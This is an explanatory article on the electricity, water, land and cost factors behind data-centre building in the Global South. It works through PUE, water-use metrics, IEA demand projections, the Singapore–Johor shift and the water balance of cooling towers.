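# Environmental and resource costs of data centres in the Global South

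## What a data centre consumes and where in the Global South they stand

A data centre is a building or campus that houses servers and their power supply, cooling and network links. Banks, hospitals, video services and AI companies rely on them. For most of the industry's history, large data centres were in the United States, Europe and East Asia, but companies now also build them in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and South and Southeast Asia. Each site needs electricity, cooling, land, and equipment made from mined metals. Developers and host governments point to investment and growth, while many residents see the sites as large new competitors for scarce water and power. Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) describes communities in Chile and Uruguay that forced Google to halt or redesign its projects.

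### Electricity in, heat out

In a data centre, servers stand in racks, steel cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage and passes through transformers, which lower the voltage, and then through batteries, which cover any interruption until backup generators start. The chips turn practically all of the electricity into heat. Fans or pipes of liquid carry the heat away from the chips, and a cooling plant releases it outdoors.

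The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, calculates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. It expects another fourfold rise by 2027, when a single rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. At the IEA's rate of 40,000 to 50,000 dollars per kilowatt, an advanced AI facility of 100 megawatts costs four to five billion dollars, including servers. Operators replace the servers every few years as newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

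The usual measure of a data centre's size is its IT load, the electrical power that the computing equipment alone draws, in megawatts (MW). Its annual electricity use, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), also depends on how hard that equipment runs. In a facility with 100 MW of IT load, running at 70% of that on average, the computers use about 613 million kWh over the 8,760 hours of a year. Facilities can run below their stated capacity because operators add servers gradually and, as the IEA notes, often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. A newspaper's "100 MW data centre" may therefore refer to the servers, the grid connection or a plan for ten years ahead, and the three can differ widely.

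Cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment add to the electricity that the computing equipment uses. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. With a PUE of 1.2, the example facility takes 736 million kWh a year from the grid. With a PUE of 1.5 it takes 920 million, and none of the extra 184 million kWh goes to computing. PUE counts all the electricity the servers use, whether or not they are doing useful work, so a hall full of idle machines can have a low PUE. A site can also lower its PUE by evaporating more water for cooling, which saves electricity.

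Comparisons with households need similar care. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that a 100 MW data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, or up to 8,760 kWh per household a year, a level typical of rich countries. According to a report by the United Nations University's water institute, summarised by Chua (2026) in *AI data centres' electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report*, 383 million kWh would cover the domestic electricity needs of nearly three million people in sub-Saharan Africa. At a PUE of 1.2, the example facility would use as much electricity as about 84,000 households on the IEA estimate, or enough for the domestic needs of well over five million people in sub-Saharan Africa on the university's figure. Both calculations are correct, and the gap between them is one reason the same building can look modest in Virginia and enormous in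 a country with a small grid.

### Water, on the site and away from it

Many cooling plants release heat by evaporating water. Others blow outside air across dry coils, which avoids evaporating water but uses more electricity. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site for each kilowatt-hour that the computing equipment consumes. At a WUE of 1, the example facility uses 613 million litres a year, or about 1.7 million a day.

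Water use can mean either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes from a river, aquifer or public supply. Consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water has evaporated. Suppose the example facility withdraws 800 million litres, evaporates 613 million and sends the remaining 187 million to the sewer. Its WUE is 1.3 if the operator counts withdrawal and 1.0 if the operator counts consumption.

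The gap between water withdrawn and water consumed is far wider for the industry as a whole. Rottenberg and colleagues report IEA estimates for 2023 of about 5,500 billion litres withdrawn worldwide and about 560 billion consumed. Much of the difference comes from power stations, which can pass river water through their condensers and return most of it, warmer. A campaigner who quotes withdrawal and a company that quotes consumption can therefore differ by a factor of ten and both be accurate. Consumption could reach 1,200 billion litres in 2030 if current trends persist.

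A data centre uses water both on site and off site, where water goes into generating its electricity and making its equipment. If the power stations on a grid consume 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour they generate, supplying the example facility's 736 million kWh consumes about 1.1 billion litres, nearly twice what the facility evaporates on site. Generating the same electricity from wind and solar farms would consume almost no water. The power station may be several hundred kilometres away, in a region where water is plentiful or even scarcer than at the data centre. An operator that switches from evaporative cooling to dry coils moves some of its water use off site.

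The effect of a data centre's water use depends on where the water comes from. Water stress is the share of a river basin's renewable water that its users withdraw. If rain and snow supply a basin with 100 billion litres a year and farms, towns and factories withdraw 30 billion, its water stress is 30%. The example facility's withdrawal of 800 million litres would raise it to 30.8%. In a basin with only 4 billion litres a year, the same withdrawal would add 20 percentage points.

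### The world total, and how much of its growth comes from AI

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) of electricity in 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, demand from data centres rose 17% that year, while total electricity demand rose 3%.

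The IEA's central projection, published in April 2026, is that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or some 3% of world electricity demand. A year earlier the agency had projected 945 TWh, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives roughly 1,000 TWh, from the agency's outlook of November 2026. That figure comes from a separate exercise, the Stated Policies Scenario, so the extra 50 TWh need not mean that the agency has raised its central projection.

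The projection has hardly changed, even though five technology companies plan to raise their capital spending by 75% in a single year. The IEA attributes this to physical constraints. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and around five for a gas turbine, a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, and makers of the memory that AI chips need cannot keep up with orders. These delays limit growth more in the next few years than in the 2030s, for which the agency's scenarios differ widely. Even for 2030, the highest case in its 2025 report had consumption tripling.

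How much of the increase is due to AI? The IEA expects AI-focused data centres, those with large numbers of specialised chips for training and running AI models, to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their 2025 level. They must therefore have used less than 155 TWh in 2025, and will add more than 310. The whole sector adds 465 TWh over the same years, so AI-focused sites account for at least two-thirds of the growth. (That 465 appears twice is a coincidence.)

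The two-thirds figure covers AI-focused data centres, however, which also do other work, while ordinary servers run some AI. Rottenberg and colleagues note that published estimates of AI's share vary widely, because companies release little data on individual workloads and researchers define AI differently. The direction is clear enough, but no one outside the companies can know the precise percentage for AI itself.

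### Where the sites are

"Global South" here means the countries of Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and much of Asia outside the established centres of wealth and technology. It is a political category with no agreed list of members. The closest to such a list is the membership of the Group of 77, the coalition through which developing countries negotiate at the United Nations. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates belong to it, although their incomes per head rival those of many European countries. China negotiates alongside the group, but it has the world's second-largest economy and is, with the United States, one of the two leading data-centre markets.

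The Gulf states count as hosts here because they import their chips and have very little fresh water, while China serves as a comparison. Other groupings are reasonable, and the choice for China changes the totals a great deal. The Star reported that the United States, Europe and China together account for about 85% of data-centre electricity. The remaining 15%, about 62 TWh in 2024, also includes Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia. Data centres in the Global South outside China must therefore have used less than 62 TWh, which is less than 85 of the example facilities would use. Nearly half the world's data centres are in the United States, according to the United Nations University report that Chua summarises.

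Public figures for individual countries are rough and measure different things. The Malaysian count comes from *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026), an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons that draws on the *Financial Times*. The Brazilian count comes from Data Center Map, a commercial directory.

| Place | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 206 sites | Directory listings | Global Voices |
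| Chile | 66 projects | Up from 6 in 2017; stage of construction not given | Global Voices |
| Argentina | 42 sites | Stage of construction not given | Global Voices |
| Uruguay | 10 sites | Stage of construction not given | Global Voices |
| Malaysia | 187 sites | Operating and planned together; 76 are in the state of Johor | Pinsent Masons |
| Southeast Asia | More than 6 GW | Proposed capacity | IEA |
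| Middle East | Almost 10 GW | Capacity of all projects in the pipeline | IEA |

The number of data centres in a country is a poor guide to how much they consume. In Uruguay, Google is building a data centre five times larger than one that Antel, the state telephone company, already runs 11 kilometres away, yet each counts as one site. In southern Brazil, Scala plans an "AI City" for which the energy ministry has authorised 1.8 gigawatts (GW), or 1,800 MW, of grid access, Global Voices reports. The project could draw as much power as 15 example facilities at full load.

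Capacity in gigawatts is a better measure, but most of the capacity quoted has not been built. The IEA calculates that the largest projects proposed for the Middle East, each of about a gigawatt, add up to about ten times the region's installed capacity. That implies an installed base of around 1 GW. Most such projects, there and elsewhere, are at a very early stage, and the agency warns that cancelling one could transform a country's outlook. War adds to the uncertainty in the Gulf. The IEA reports that combatants have targeted data centres, and it does not yet know how the conflict will affect where companies build.

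Texas, which publishes unusually clear data, shows how far proposals can exceed construction. By January 2026, according to the IEA, developers of large projects there, mainly data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 GW to a grid whose record demand was 85 GW. Not all of that is expected to be built. Capacity announced in Johor or Abu Dhabi warrants at least as much scepticism, and probably more where the grid is weaker.

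The other main host countries differ in how much capacity is already running. Mexico has working sites, including some that Scala operates, and Microsoft opened a group of data centres around Querétaro in 2024. India has an established industry and a growing list of proposals, including a gigawatt-scale campus that Google announced at Visakhapatnam in 2025. The government encouraged such proposals with new tax incentives in its 2026 budget. Indonesia has a significant pipeline, but the IEA describes many of its projects as early-stage. South Africa has a longer record than Kenya, with Microsoft data centres in Johannesburg and Cape Town since 2019. Kenya's best-known project is a geothermal-powered campus that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 proposed in 2024, starting at 100 MW with the aim of reaching 1 GW.

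Few of the data centres in these counts are the AI kind that drives the world projections. Chua reports that only 32 countries had AI-specialised sites in late 2025, and that most of Africa and South America had none. Existing sites in those regions mainly serve ordinary computing at lower densities, while the proposed ones would bring AI loads. Where proposed sites are being built, they can have a large effect on a national grid, even though data centres account for a small share of global demand growth. The IEA estimates that share at slightly less than 10% of the growth in electricity demand to 2030, compared with as much as one-fifth in Malaysia.

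## Why companies build in these places

Companies building data centres in the Global South weigh much more than the cheap resources and labour that critics often say attract them. They first ask whether a site can get enough electricity, how soon and at what price. They then consider land, water, tax and permits, followed by the distance to customers and the laws on where companies may keep data.

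### Power, and the cost of waiting for it

A delay in connecting a data centre is expensive because the servers are expensive. At the IEA's rate, the 100 MW example facility costs $4 billion to $5 billion when fitted out for AI. The building and its power and cooling plant account for roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion of that, at the prices Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* gives for most large markets. Suppose the servers cost $3 billion and last five years. Each month they stand idle wastes $50 million. A site where electricity is two cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour would save the facility about $15 million a year, so one month's delay cancels more than three years of savings. A developer can put off buying the servers until the connection is ready, but then it loses the income they would have earned.

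In a consultancy's 2026 industry survey, reported in Technical Review Middle East's *Middle East ranked most cost-competitive for data centre builds*, 56% of respondents named securing enough power as the main obstacle to finishing a project. Some 52% said that a utility connection typically takes one to two years, and another 32% reported waits of more than two years.

Countries with spare generating capacity can sell it to data centres. Spare capacity is usually measured by the reserve margin, the percentage by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand. *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, 2026) puts Malaysia's at 28% to 36% over 2024–2030, against a recommended 20% to 35%. Developers can use up spare capacity quickly. By December 2024 they had applied for more than 11,000 MW of supply in Malaysia, about 40% of the 27,000 MW of generating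 capacity on the peninsula.

The price of electricity also matters, though less than its availability. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the example facility pays $74 million a year, and each one-cent change in the price changes the bill by about $7 million. Malaysia's average tariff in 2024 was the lowest among the ASEAN-5, a group of large Southeast Asian economies, and AMRO finds that it also compared well with tariffs in rich countries.

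Cheap power by itself attracts little data centre investment. The *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, says abundant low-cost hydropower helped Paraguay attract more than $540 million of telecommunications projects in 2025, a category that includes data centres. That sum would pay for about an eighth of one 100 MW AI facility. UNCTAD observes that hyperscale projects, the very large ones run by or for companies such as Google and Microsoft, remain concentrated in the few countries with the infrastructure, energy capacity and market size for them.

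### Land, water and tax

A large campus needs flat, industrially zoned land near a high-voltage line. Such land is scarce in the established Asian hubs, and Turner & Townsend lists land availability and a shortage of contractors among the reasons Tokyo, Singapore and Zurich are the most expensive cities in its index. Costs in and around Tokyo have pushed some developers to Osaka and others abroad.

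The price of water has little effect on where companies build. If a utility charges one dollar per 1,000 litres, the example facility's annual withdrawal of 800 million litres costs $800,000, about 1% of its electricity bill. If evaporating that water lowers its PUE from 1.3 to 1.2, the facility saves 61 million kWh a year, worth about $6 million. At ordinary prices, an operator therefore saves money by evaporating water wherever a utility will supply it, in dry basins as well as wet ones. Developers need a dependable supply and permission to use it, which is why AMRO counts Malaysia's rainfall, reservoirs and low water stress among the country's attractions.

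Tax relief can be a large incentive to build. Malaysia's main scheme, Digital Ecosystem Acceleration, lets a new digital infrastructure company choose between an investment tax allowance, which sets 60% or 100% of its capital spending against taxable income, and a special income tax rate of 10% or 15%. Existing companies can claim an allowance of 30% or 60%. The percentage depends on conditions such as the size of the investment, the number of full-time local employees, the development of local suppliers and the use of green technology. At Malaysia's standard corporate rate of 24%, a 100% allowance saves $24 million for each $100 million of qualifying spending, provided that the company earns enough profit to use it. A second programme, Malaysia Digital, grants benefits case by case, including exemption from import duties, which matters because data centre companies import most of their equipment.

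India's 2026 budget offered a longer tax break, which Jishnu (2026) describes in *Global resistance to AI data centres hardens* as a 20-year tax holiday for data centres. The finance minister said that February that the holiday runs to 2047 and covers foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from data centres in India, provided they serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Unlike Malaysia's allowance, which grows with a company's spending on the site, India's holiday is worth more as the company earns more there from customers abroad. Brazil's regime, Redata, ties tax relief to environmental conditions.

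Governments that can afford subsidies and tax concessions have an advantage in attracting data centres. In its chapter on industrial policy, UNCTAD advises developing countries against competing through large subsidies, which many cannot sustain. Tax concessions also do not speed up a slow permit system. AMRO reports that Indonesia, unlike Malaysia or Singapore, has no single office through which investors can obtain approvals, and that delays in securing its tax exemptions discourage them. India has a national single-window system and a group of officials who follow large projects through the approval process. A six-month delay in a permit costs a developer as much as a six-month delay in a grid connection, and local opposition can cause permit delays. Pinsent Masons advises companies in Malaysia to allow time for protests, which have now reached Johor and other states.

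### Cables, customers and control over data

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so every 100 kilometres between a user and a server adds a millisecond to the round trip. Payments and video calls require many round trips, so the companies that run these services want servers near their users and near the places where undersea cables come ashore. Singapore has a dense network of cables and landing sites. Fortaleza, on the Atlantic coast of north-eastern Brazil, attracts companies for a similar reason.

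AI models can be trained much farther from users than where their requests are answered, because no customer is waiting for each step. Developers can therefore build training sites further from the big cities to get power and tax relief. Ordinary cloud data centres stay near their customers, which helps explain why existing capacity is spread unevenly. In *Data Centres* (2026), the property consultancy Knight Frank puts live capacity in 2025 at 586 MW in Mumbai and 16 MW in Nairobi. It expects Mumbai to reach 866 MW and Nairobi 70 MW by 2027.

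Laws can make a local site necessary even when building elsewhere would be cheaper. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store data on Indian payments only in India, so a foreign card network cannot serve the country solely from data centres in Singapore. Politics can also affect where companies build. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO) considers Malaysia attractive to both American and Chinese companies because it has stayed neutral as the two countries separate their technology industries.

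Neutrality has also brought scrutiny. Under pressure from the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China, Malaysia has tightened its rules on chip shipments and now monitors more closely how data centres use the chips. Pinsent Masons reports that Nvidia also examines its Malaysian buyers more closely. Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a $390 million case over the suspected sale of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

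Finally, some governments want their own computing capacity. Saudi Arabia has created an AI company, HUMAIN, and the United Arab Emirates backs the expansion of G42 and of Khazna, a data-centre operator. Knight Frank expects live capacity in Abu Dhabi to grow from 434 MW in 2025 to 1,117 MW in 2027. In such projects the host government is also partly the customer and the investor, and it may accept a higher cost for control over the machines. UNCTAD finds that companies, too, now sometimes put concerns about security and supply ahead of cost when they choose locations.

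### From Singapore to Johor

Most of these factors apply along the border between Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor. In 2019 Singapore, already one of Asia's largest data-centre hubs, stopped new large-scale data-centre construction amid concern about how much electricity and land the sector was using on a small island. The ban lasted until 2022. Johor, across a narrow strait, had almost no data-centre capacity in 2020.

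According to AMRO, Johor had 397 MW of data-centre capacity at 12 sites by 2024, nearly 80% of Malaysia's operating total. The Klang Valley, the region around Kuala Lumpur that had been the country's data-centre hub since the 1990s, had 107 MW at 37 sites. The average site was about 33 MW in Johor and 3 MW in the Klang Valley. AMRO also describes more than half of Johor's data centres as larger than 100 MW. This presumably refers to the planned size of each campus, since seven of the 12 operating sites at that size would total more than 700 MW, well above Johor's 397 MW.

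Growth then sped up. Knight Frank puts Johor's live capacity at 872 MW in 2025 and forecasts 1,152 MW in 2026 and 1,740 MW in 2027. Its figures for Singapore over the same years are 1,110, 1,126 and 1,154 MW, so on this forecast Johor overtakes Singapore in 2026. For Malaysia as a whole, AMRO projects a rise from 0.86–1 GW at the end of 2025 to 3–4 GW by 2029.

AMRO says Singapore's ban on new data centres helped Johor's industry grow, but does not say by how much. It also lists Johor's cheap power, ample water, few earthquakes, and closeness to Singapore's cables and skilled staff, whom Johor's operators sometimes call on for urgent repairs. The Klang Valley shares Johor's national tax schemes and the peninsula's power system, and had a head start of two decades, yet the large projects went to Johor. Cheap electricity and tax relief therefore cannot explain the difference, but closeness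 to Singapore can, perhaps along with land and the Klang Valley's occasional power cuts.

Singapore formally ended the ban in 2022 and now approves new data centres that meet sustainability requirements, but AMRO judges that the scheme suits some smaller operators better than hyperscale companies. In practice the restriction has continued for the largest projects, which is consistent with Johor's continued growth. Some of the electricity that Singapore declined to supply now comes from Malaysian power stations, which still burn coal.

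In July 2025 Malaysia revised its electricity tariffs. AMRO estimates that data centres' bills could rise by 10% to 14% and that the change could narrow the country's price advantage. For the example facility at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the increase would be $7 million to $10 million a year, which is small compared with the value of starting a month earlier. There is no clear sign that developers have turned away. Stan (2026), in *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*, reports a forecast by the research firm Arizton in which Malaysia still leads the region's pipeline. However, companies decided to build much of the capacity due by 2027 before the tariff changed, so any deterrent effect would appear later.

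### Cheap resources and cheap labour

Construction costs are one way to test the claim that companies choose poorer countries because they are cheap. Turner & Townsend's annual index compares cities by construction cost per watt of capacity in a standard facility. It includes site management, the building shell, and mechanical and electrical work, but not servers. The figures below for Southeast Asia and Shanghai come from *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* (Ngo, 2025), those for Johannesburg and Nairobi from iAfrica, and those for 2026 from Technical Review Middle East.

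| Place | US dollars per watt | Edition of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 15.20 | 2025 |
| Singapore | 14.53 | 2025 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 11.37 | 2025 |
| Jakarta | 11.21 | 2025 |
| Paris | 10.80 | 2025 |
| Lagos | 10.50 | 2025 |
| Johannesburg | 10.06 | 2025 |
| Dublin | 10.00 | 2025 |
| Atlanta | 9.90 | 2025 |
| Nairobi | 9.74 | 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | 9.20 | 2026 |
| Mumbai | 6.83 | 2026 |
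| Shanghai | 6.12 | 2025 |

The two editions are only roughly comparable. Tokyo's figure rose by a fifth between them and Shanghai's fell. Even so, building a data centre costs more in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta than in Paris or Atlanta, and about the same in Johannesburg and Nairobi as in Atlanta. Part of the reason is the local industry's inexperience. Lagos entered the 2024 index as the seventh most expensive city because developers had to create supply chains and expertise from scratch, and it dropped to 27th a year later as these became established.

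India is the clear exception. *India's data-centre allure costs at least a third lower* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives a construction cost of $6 million to $7 million per megawatt, against about $10 million to $14 million in the United States. At the midpoints of these ranges, a 100 MW facility costs $550 million less to build in India, a saving of about an eighth of the full cost of an AI facility. Most of that full cost goes on servers, which cost much the same everywhere.

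Wages explain some of the difference in construction costs between regions, though nobody has published a figure that isolates them. In the United States, mechanical and electrical work makes up 76% of the construction cost of an air-cooled data centre and 81% of a liquid-cooled one, according to Turner & Townsend. Those shares cover both equipment, such as chillers and transformers, and the pay of the people who install it. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) lists labour markets among the regional conditions that affect profit margins, and attributes regional cost differences mainly to construction and much less to equipment prices. Labour can therefore account for a good part of the cost difference between two places even if it is a modest part of the total in both.

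Wages matter very little once a site is running. Most data centres employ 30 to 50 permanent staff, according to AMRO. Fifty people at $60,000 a year would cost $3 million, about as much as the example facility would save each year if its electricity price fell by 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

UNCTAD tracks greenfield projects, in which a company announces a new facility in a foreign country. Data centres accounted for more than $270 billion of these in 2025, over a fifth of the total for all industries. UNCTAD's *Global FDI up 14% in 2025* (2026) ranks the host countries by data centre investment in the first three quarters of the year. The top three were France with $69 billion, the United States with $29 billion and South Korea with $21 billion, all countries where labour is expensive. Brazil followed with $10 billion, Thailand with $9 billion, India with $7 billion and Malaysia with $4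 billion. Together these four received 18% of the money that went to the top ten.

That ranking, however, depends heavily on a few large announcements. Two of them, from the Emirati fund MGX and the Canadian investor Brookfield, account for nearly $60 billion of France's total. The data also exclude companies that build in their home country, and so miss most of the American boom. The later *World Investment Report 2026* includes large projects in the Global South: $40.6 billion from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in Brazil, $14.5 billion from Google's parent, Alphabet, in India, and $5.5 billion from Microsoft in the United Arab Emirates. The Brazilian project alone exceeds the $38 billion that UNCTAD had estimated for the United States over the whole year. All of these are announcements, and companies may spend less, or later, than they say.

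The poorest countries give the strongest evidence against the claim that cheap labour is the main attraction. Between 2020 and 2025, low-income and lower-middle-income economies received only about 10% of investment in what UNCTAD calls strategic sectors, including AI infrastructure, semiconductors and critical minerals, compared with more than 20% in other sectors. If cheap labour were the main attraction, their share of strategic investment should have been at least as large. Announced data-centre investment in these countries rose by 44% in 2025, but India is one of them and probably accounts for much of the increase.

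Growth is not moving decisively away from the countries that already dominate the industry. Knight Frank expects Dallas alone to add about 2,070 MW of capacity between 2025 and 2027, more than the 1,480 MW it forecasts for Johor and Jakarta combined.

Cheap resources and labour explain the location of data centres better in some countries than in others. Malaysia offered cheap power and plentiful water, which helped make Johor's growth possible. Companies did not build there for cheap labour. AMRO describes a shortage of skilled workers, many of whom leave for better jobs in Singapore, and construction is expensive. Cheap power best explains building in Paraguay, though on a small scale. In Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, neither cheap resources nor cheap labour explains much, because building costs are close to those of Atlanta and the existing sites mainly serve nearby users. Kenya's proposed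 geothermal campus would be an exception, since its main selling point is steam from the ground.

The Gulf has plentiful energy and fairly cheap construction, but fresh water is very scarce and government ambitions drive much of the investment. Brazil attracts foreign capital to both renewable energy and data centres, but one ByteDance project is so much larger than the others that the country's investment total reflects the company's plans more than Brazilian costs.

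Companies building in India benefit from cheap construction, the tax holiday and a very large domestic market, but cheap resources are harder to find. Jishnu describes the country as more water-stressed, and shorter of electricity, than many of the places where residents have blocked data centres. Companies are going to India despite its scarce water.

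## How cooling uses water, and how much

A data centre in a dry region does not have to use much water. The 100 MW example facility could evaporate more than a billion litres a year or almost none, depending on the cooling system its owner installs. Published estimates of water use also vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviewed 31 studies and found that their assumptions could produce figures for American data centres in 2030 that differ 24-fold.

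### From the chip to the outside air

Masanet, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes cooling as a chain of loops that carry heat out of the building. The IT cooling loop is nearest the chips. In an air-cooled hall, fans blow cool air through the racks, where it picks up heat. In a liquid-cooled hall, pumps push treated water or another coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. The heat then passes into the primary loop of chilled water through a heat exchanger, where two fluids flow on either side of a thin wall without mixing. A chiller, which works like a household refrigerator, moves the heat from that water to its own hot side. A final loop carries the heat outdoors, and most of the water is used there.

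In an open cooling tower, nozzles spray the warm water downwards while fans draw outside air up through it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water returns to the chiller. In a dry cooler, fans blow outside air over coils that contain the hot liquid, as in a car radiator, and no water evaporates. The liquid cannot become colder than the air, and in practice it stays about 5°C warmer.

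Hybrid systems operate without water for most of the year. On hot days they spray water into the incoming air to cool it before it reaches the coils. A related design blows outside air straight through the server hall, first passing it over wet pads when it needs cooling.

Immersion cooling replaces the fans and metal plates. Operators submerge the servers in a tank of fluid that does not conduct electricity, and pumps carry the warm fluid to a heat exchanger. The heat must still leave the building through a cooling tower or a dry cooler, so an immersion system saves water only if it uses a dry cooler.

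A "closed loop", a phrase developers often use to reassure residents, can still depend on evaporation. The liquid loops inside the building are normally closed even when the last step is an open tower. In closed-circuit cooling towers, the coolant stays in sealed pipes while a separate spray of water evaporates from the outside. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of American data centres and public water systems, gives an example from Indiana, where the owner of a data centre describes a closed loop that recirculates the same water but has also secured 30 million litres a day, mainly for evaporative cooling in peak heat.

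Filling the closed loops takes little water. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop of a 100 MW data centre needs between 468,000 and 1.5 million litres, the amount three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. Operators occasionally flush and refill the loops. A developer who reports only the first fill leaves out these refills and any water the outdoor equipment evaporates.

Newer AI hardware could make dry cooling easier. Masanet calculates that if racks can accept coolant at 45°C, a dry cooler can work without a chiller until the outside air reaches 40°C, which covers most hours of the year in most climates. In Abu Dhabi, however, temperatures peak at 50°C (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026, *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*), and on such afternoons the operator must run a chiller or spray water. Han and colleagues add that liquid-cooled AI racks still release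 about 20% or more of their heat into the hall's air, and cooling that air requires lower supply temperatures than cooling the chips.

### How much water evaporates

Evaporation removes a lot of heat because turning water into vapour takes far more energy than warming it. Warming a litre of water by 10°C absorbs about 0.012 kWh, while evaporating it absorbs about 0.68 kWh (2,450 kilojoules, at 3,600 kilojoules per kilowatt-hour). Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation therefore takes about 1.5 litres of water.

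The electricity that drives the chillers and pumps also ends up as heat. With a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour of computing produces 1.2 kWh of heat, and removing all of it by evaporation takes about 1.8 litres of water. With a PUE of 1.8, it takes about 2.6 litres. Real towers evaporate less than this in cool weather, because the passing air removes some of the heat by warming up, and more in very hot, dry weather, because the spray also cools the incoming air.

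The tower must also take in more water than it evaporates. Salts and minerals stay behind when water evaporates, and they would eventually clog the equipment, so the operator regularly drains some of the concentrated water. The trade calls the drained water blowdown and the fresh supply make-up. Let *E* be the evaporation, *B* the blowdown and *M* the make-up, and let *C* be the number of times saltier the blowdown is than the supply. Two balances then hold:

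- Water in equals water out, so *M* = *E* + *B*.
- Salt in equals salt out, so *M* = *C* × *B*.

Replacing *B* in the water balance with *M*/*C* gives *M* = *E* × *C*/(*C* − 1).

The example facility evaporates about 1.1 billion litres a year at 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. If the operator drains the water when it is twice as salty as the supply, the facility takes in 2.2 billion litres. At four times it takes in about 1.5 billion, and at eight times about 1.3 billion. Most of the saving comes from going from two to four times. Salty or hard supply water limits how concentrated the water can get before the operator has to drain it.

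The formula also gives the share of a tower's intake that evaporates, (*C* − 1)/*C*. Han and colleagues find that American data centres typically evaporate 70% to 90% of the water they withdraw, which corresponds to a *C* of about 3 to 10. Homes evaporate or otherwise consume only 5% to 15% and send the rest to the sewer, where a treatment plant can recover it. A company therefore understates its effect if it compares the water its data centre evaporates with the water that homes take from the tap. Comparing consumption in both cases gives a number of homes about 7 to 20 times larger. Masanet found that 18 of the 31 studies used everyday comparisons, and that only seven of those were reasonably like for like and cited sources.

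### Litres per kilowatt-hour at real and modelled sites

Operators can base WUE on either withdrawal or consumption, and the standards do not specify which to use. The original definition, published in 2011 by the Green Grid, an industry group, refers only to "annual water usage". A later international standard has several categories. One counts all the water entering the site, and another subtracts water that leaves it for certain kinds of reuse. None of the studies that Masanet assessed stated which category its values belonged to.

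| Cooling arrangement | Litres per kWh of computing | Basis of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 1.8–3.0 | Range from earlier research | Syed and colleagues |
| Mostly air-cooled racks with evaporation, United States | 2.5 | Highest national average that a study assumed for 2030 | Masanet |
| Mixed systems at 12 large operators, United States | 0.06–1.36 | Company averages for 2024, some partly estimated | Han and colleagues |
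| Large shift to advanced liquid cooling, United States | 0.22 | Lowest national average that a study assumed for 2030 | Masanet |
| Immersion | 0.05 | Value implied by a model | Syed and colleagues |

The company averages are the closest of these figures to measurements, but they are a poor guide to a particular building in Chennai or Riyadh. They are low because they combine sites that evaporate water all year with sites that rarely do, and because many American sites are in mild climates. The example facility would use about 31 million litres a year at 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour and 1.1 billion at 1.8, so the choice of cooling plant changes on-site use by a factor of 36.

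Syed and colleagues applied such values to four places where governments want their own AI computing capacity. They modelled a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips in 128 server units. Each unit draws up to 10.2 kW, so the cluster has an IT load of 1.31 MW and would use 11.4 million kWh a year at full power. The results for evaporative cooling are below, with the implied litres per kilowatt-hour.

| Country | Million litres a year | Implied litres per kWh |
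|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 3.0 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 2.8 |
| India | 22.9 | 2.0 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1.2 |

Immersion cooling cuts the figure for the Emirates by 98%, to 0.57 million litres. This saving depends on using dry equipment outdoors, because a cooling tower connected to the same tanks would evaporate a great deal of water.

The cluster is identical in every country, so the whole ranking comes from the WUE values that Syed and colleagues chose. They adjusted these for local climate but do not explain how, and Kenya's value is below the range of 1.8 to 3.0 that they cite for evaporative cooling. The Emirates' value of 3.0 looks more like the water a cooling tower takes in, including blowdown, than the water it consumes. Even at a PUE of 1.8, the higher of the two they modelled, the heat would evaporate only about 2.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, although very hot air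 could account for part of the gap.

Syed and colleagues also assume that servers draw full power all year. They call their power estimates conservative lower bounds, but 10.2 kW is the most a server unit draws, and few clusters run at full power constantly. The water totals are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the machines they cover. Syed and colleagues present them as order-of-magnitude estimates for comparing countries, which is a fair description.

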